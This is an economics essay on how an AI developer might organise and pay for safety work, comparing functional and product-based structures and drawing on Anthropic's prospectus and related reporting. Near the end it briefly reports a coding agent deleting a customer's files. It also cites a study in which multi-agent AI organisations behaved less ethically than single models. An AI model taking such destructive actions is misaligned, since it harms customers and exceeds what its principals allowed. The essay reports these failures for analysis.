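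A developer can share research costs between products without distorting their accounts if it charges each product a fixed sum. The charge lowers measured profit but does not change what a manager gains by raising it. A charge based on revenue does change that gain. Suppose the assistant has revenue of 10, the coding agent has revenue of 6 and their shared research costs 6. If the assistant's revenue rises to 11, its charge rises from 3.75 to 3.88, and the coding agent's falls from 2.25 to 2.12. The coding agent's measured profit therefore rises as if the assistant's staff had helped it, when they have done nothing for it.

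Scarce computing power is a harder problem. Anthropic has said that its customers want more than it can supply, so a product that uses more leaves less for the others. In the first half of 2026, the company earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. If one product takes a dollar's worth of computing from another, charging the first product a dollar could greatly understate the loss.

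If the product accounts became useless, the owner would have to pay everyone based on the whole firm's profit. In the earlier case without spillovers, this would cut the product-based organisation's surplus from 1.00 to 0.67, the same as the functional one's. When one function is more valuable, the functional organisation would do better, because the owner could still give its heads different pay slopes. Poor product accounts therefore weaken the case for organising by product, but revenue and serving costs are probably clear enough to preserve part of it.

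### Managers who own shares

Company shares tie pay to the whole firm even when the firm has good accounts for each product. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025. About three-quarters of this was stock units and options that vested over time, and the stock units also depended on the IPO going ahead. None of the reported conditions concerned a single product's results or a safety target. However, these terms are for top executives, and a head of safety's pay might differ.

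Staff hold large stakes too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) puts the paper gain on all outstanding options at $98.2 billion in June 2026. Options can encourage gambles, because holders lose nothing more once the share price falls below the exercise price. But these options had an average exercise price of $2.89, and a share purchase in April valued the stock at $25.91 a share. The price would have to fall by almost 90% before the average option became worthless, so most of the options probably affect their holders much as shares would.

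A product head who owns shares in the firm has the same stake in every product. This helps her take account of spillovers, but it removes the advantage of paying her on one product's profit. In the example with θ = 0.1, if all pay depended on the whole firm's profit, the firm would earn about 0.79 under either structure.

Free-riding also remains a problem. Some investors have discussed valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, an engineer with $15 million of shares would own one part in 100,000 of the company, so preventing a $1 billion fall in its value would save her only $10,000.

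Some employees also want more than money. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees will get a special class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of theirs. A pledge does not remove the financial incentive, since a higher share price means more money for the charity. But if staff would do safety work without a bonus, the developer can pay a separate head of safety a flat salary, which strengthens the case for functional organisation.

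### Safety work that the accounts miss

Developers do capture some of the value of safety as profit. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is plausible for companies that let an agent edit their code, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI models, which could also expose the company to liability and harm its reputation.

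Other safety work lowers measured profit. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. At that rate, its $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months included roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion from violators. Some were probably rival developers training models on Claude's answers, so not all of these violations concern safety. Still, a product head or head of safety whose pay depends on sales would earn less by finding and removing such customers, which is a reason to pay the head of safety in some other way.

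*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may also keep developers from thoroughly studying or publicising the harms of products they already sell. If so, the accounts would be incomplete partly because nobody had looked thoroughly for the harm.

With θ = 0.9, the functional organisation keeps its lead in training-level work unless the accounts record less than about 42% of that work's value. Below this level, profit-based pay gives a head of safety too little reason to work, and the owner earns more with product heads. Unrecorded safety work therefore strengthens the case for a product organisation if the developer relies on profit-based pay, but it strengthens the case for a functional one if the developer can pay a separate head of safety a salary for work she already wants to do.

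### An owner who does not only want profit

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

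Financial Express' second *Anthropic IPO* article (2026) reports that the trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, while outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares as well as cash. Fixed pay suits people whose job is to consider effects that the share price does not reflect.

These arrangements may change less than they appear to. Zvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, there is some evidence that the company accepts costs for safety. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing. A purely profit-seeking owner might have done the same to avoid an expensive theft or accident.

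An owner who cares about outsiders has a stronger reason to choose a functional head when spillovers are fairly large. Let h be the value this owner places on the harm to outsiders that one unit of safety effort prevents. Managers' pay still depends only on profit. At θ = 0.5, the functional organisation becomes better for the owner once h exceeds about 0.44, or 30% of what the same effort adds to profit. This threshold is lower than the 0.67 calculated earlier because the owner now also adjusts pay to encourage more safety work. At θ = 0.1, h would have to exceed about 2.7, so even a developer with a strong mission would usually leave product-level safeguards to product heads.

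### Structures that last a year

The model has one period, in which the owner chooses a structure, sets pay and sees the results. AI developers often change their structure before they see the results, as OpenAI has with its safety teams. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, which probably made some reorganisation unavoidable.

If training-level work yields its benefits evenly over three years but the head of the unit doing it keeps her job for only one, a bonus based on her unit's results reflects a third of the work's value. In the example with θ = 0.9, this would reverse the ranking, with product heads earning 0.99 and functional heads 0.94. Safeguards for one product probably show results sooner, so reorganisations do less damage to the incentive to work on them.

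Shares reduce this problem because employees keep them when they change jobs within the company. Krishna Rao, for example, received options when he became Anthropic's chief financial officer in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest were due to vest monthly over the next three years. Frequent reorganisation therefore weakens the case for functional organisation mainly where bonuses depend on a unit's own results.

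### Spillovers between safety and capabilities

In the model, spillovers are positive and stay within a function, but in AI development they often cross between functions. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can advance an AI model's capabilities. For instance, training an AI model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

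This kind of benefit fits the model fairly easily. Safety work that also improves features adds more to profit, which raises β. If it also makes safety the more valuable function, the case for functional organisation becomes somewhat stronger.

Capability work can also make every product more dangerous, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. In the earlier example of the fast-charging mode, this kind of negative spillover from features increased the functional organisation's lead.

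The larger problem is that the profit equations leave out how capability and safety affect each other's value. In AI development, a change to either can undo the other. This is a reason to let one person decide on both, but when products share a model, that person would be the head of model development, not a product head.

### Safety under the head of model development

A developer whose single research organisation trains one model for all its products is already partly functional. It would struggle to divide training-level safety between product heads, because all the products use the same weights. The more practical choice is between giving this work its own head and putting it under the head of model development, as OpenAI has done since July 2026.

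Here both tasks concern one shared AI model, and the developer has to decide whether one person or two should do them. The economic model of Besanko and colleagues does not include this choice, because its tasks belong to two separate products.

A smaller calculation with the same equations shows part of the trade-off. It assumes that safety and capability work on the model are equally valuable and that the developer has one noisy measure of their combined results. With rσ² = 2 and no effort competition (δ = 0), having one head for both yields 0.50. Having two separate heads yields 0.33, because two people bear the same risk. Separate heads yield more only when δ exceeds about 0.30.

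If the measure records only half the value of safety work, separate heads still start to earn more than a joint head at almost the same point, when δ is about 0.29. But a separate head does more safety work than a joint head once δ exceeds about 0.23, and a joint head does none once δ reaches 0.5. When δ is between 0.23 and 0.29, an owner who wants only profit will therefore choose the joint head and get less safety work.

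The calculation leaves out the joint head's knowledge of the model and Hopkins's main concern, that people hide bad news from a superior who wants to launch. Dessein and colleagues expect company-wide functional managers to have weaker incentives based on broad results, and business-unit managers to have stronger incentives based on their own unit's results. On this view, company shares would suit a separate head of training-level safety fairly well.

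Control of computing power may matter more than either form of pay. Gan asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or capability research. In his model, the answer depends on how much customers would gain when capability research finishes and frees its computing power. He notes that at least 73% of one lab's computing spending in 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This is above the 64% research share at which taking the computing from capability research becomes the better choice in his model, even if customers could use everything that research later frees.

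The margin is smaller than it looks, because the 73% includes free access to Claude. Excluding free access, Tom's Hardware estimates at least 66%, which still includes safety research and internal use. If Gan is right, though, extra computing for safety should often come from projects run by the head of model development. If she also led safety, she would have to take it from work she wants to finish, while a separate head of safety would have to persuade her or appeal to the chief executive.

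### What economists have studied so far

Recent economic research on AI safety has mainly been about whole companies. Gan treats a lab as a single decision-maker. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies incentives between companies in an AI supply chain, not those of managers inside one company.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between labs, each of which devotes a fixed share of its computing to safety. When the paper raises this share to 25% for every lab, racing labs increase capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, but the faster race cancels part of the gain. A better internal structure could similarly lose part of its safety benefit if it made leaders more confident about moving quickly.

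The closest experiment is in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which compared 90 simulated consultancies of 3 to 16 AI agents with hierarchical, flat, hub-and-spoke or random structures. Structure made little difference to the gap in behaviour between these organisations and single models. Organisations scored higher on ethics and lower on business results when more of their agents were told to behave well. This fits the view that incentives matter more than structure, but the agents had instructions rather than incentives such as pay or careers.

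None of this work tests whether a head of safety, a head of model development or product heads would make a developer's models safer.

### The case against applying the model

Nobody has measured the inputs to these calculations at an AI developer, so a critic could reject all of the results. The ranking for training-level work depends heavily on those inputs. At θ = 0.9, product heads earn more once δ exceeds about 0.22, which is fairly mild competition between tasks. In the earlier table, the spillover needed for the functional form to win ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, depending on the cost of risk, so lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 could by itself change the ranking.

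A developer could estimate some of these values by training two copies of a model, one with a particular safety method and one without, and counting how many failures the method prevents in each product. That would give a rough technical θ for frequent failures. It would not show how much profit the work protects, or how hard managers would work under different contracts.

Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. If safety staff cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would save $500 million a year on average, but the accounts would show no saving in almost every year. The model also assumes normally distributed errors, which fit such losses poorly, so its ranking of the two structures may not hold for them.

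Most of the harm could also fall outside the company. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion could bear at most 15% of the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competing AI firms are largely putting off the problem of catastrophic risk, and that their managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. It proposes compulsory insurance, partly because insurers do not have to choose between safety and other kinds of research.

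This objection is strongest for the most dangerous models, where nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders and no developer has experienced such a loss. It is weaker for everyday failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, because these happen often enough for developers to count them and the customer can switch to a competitor.
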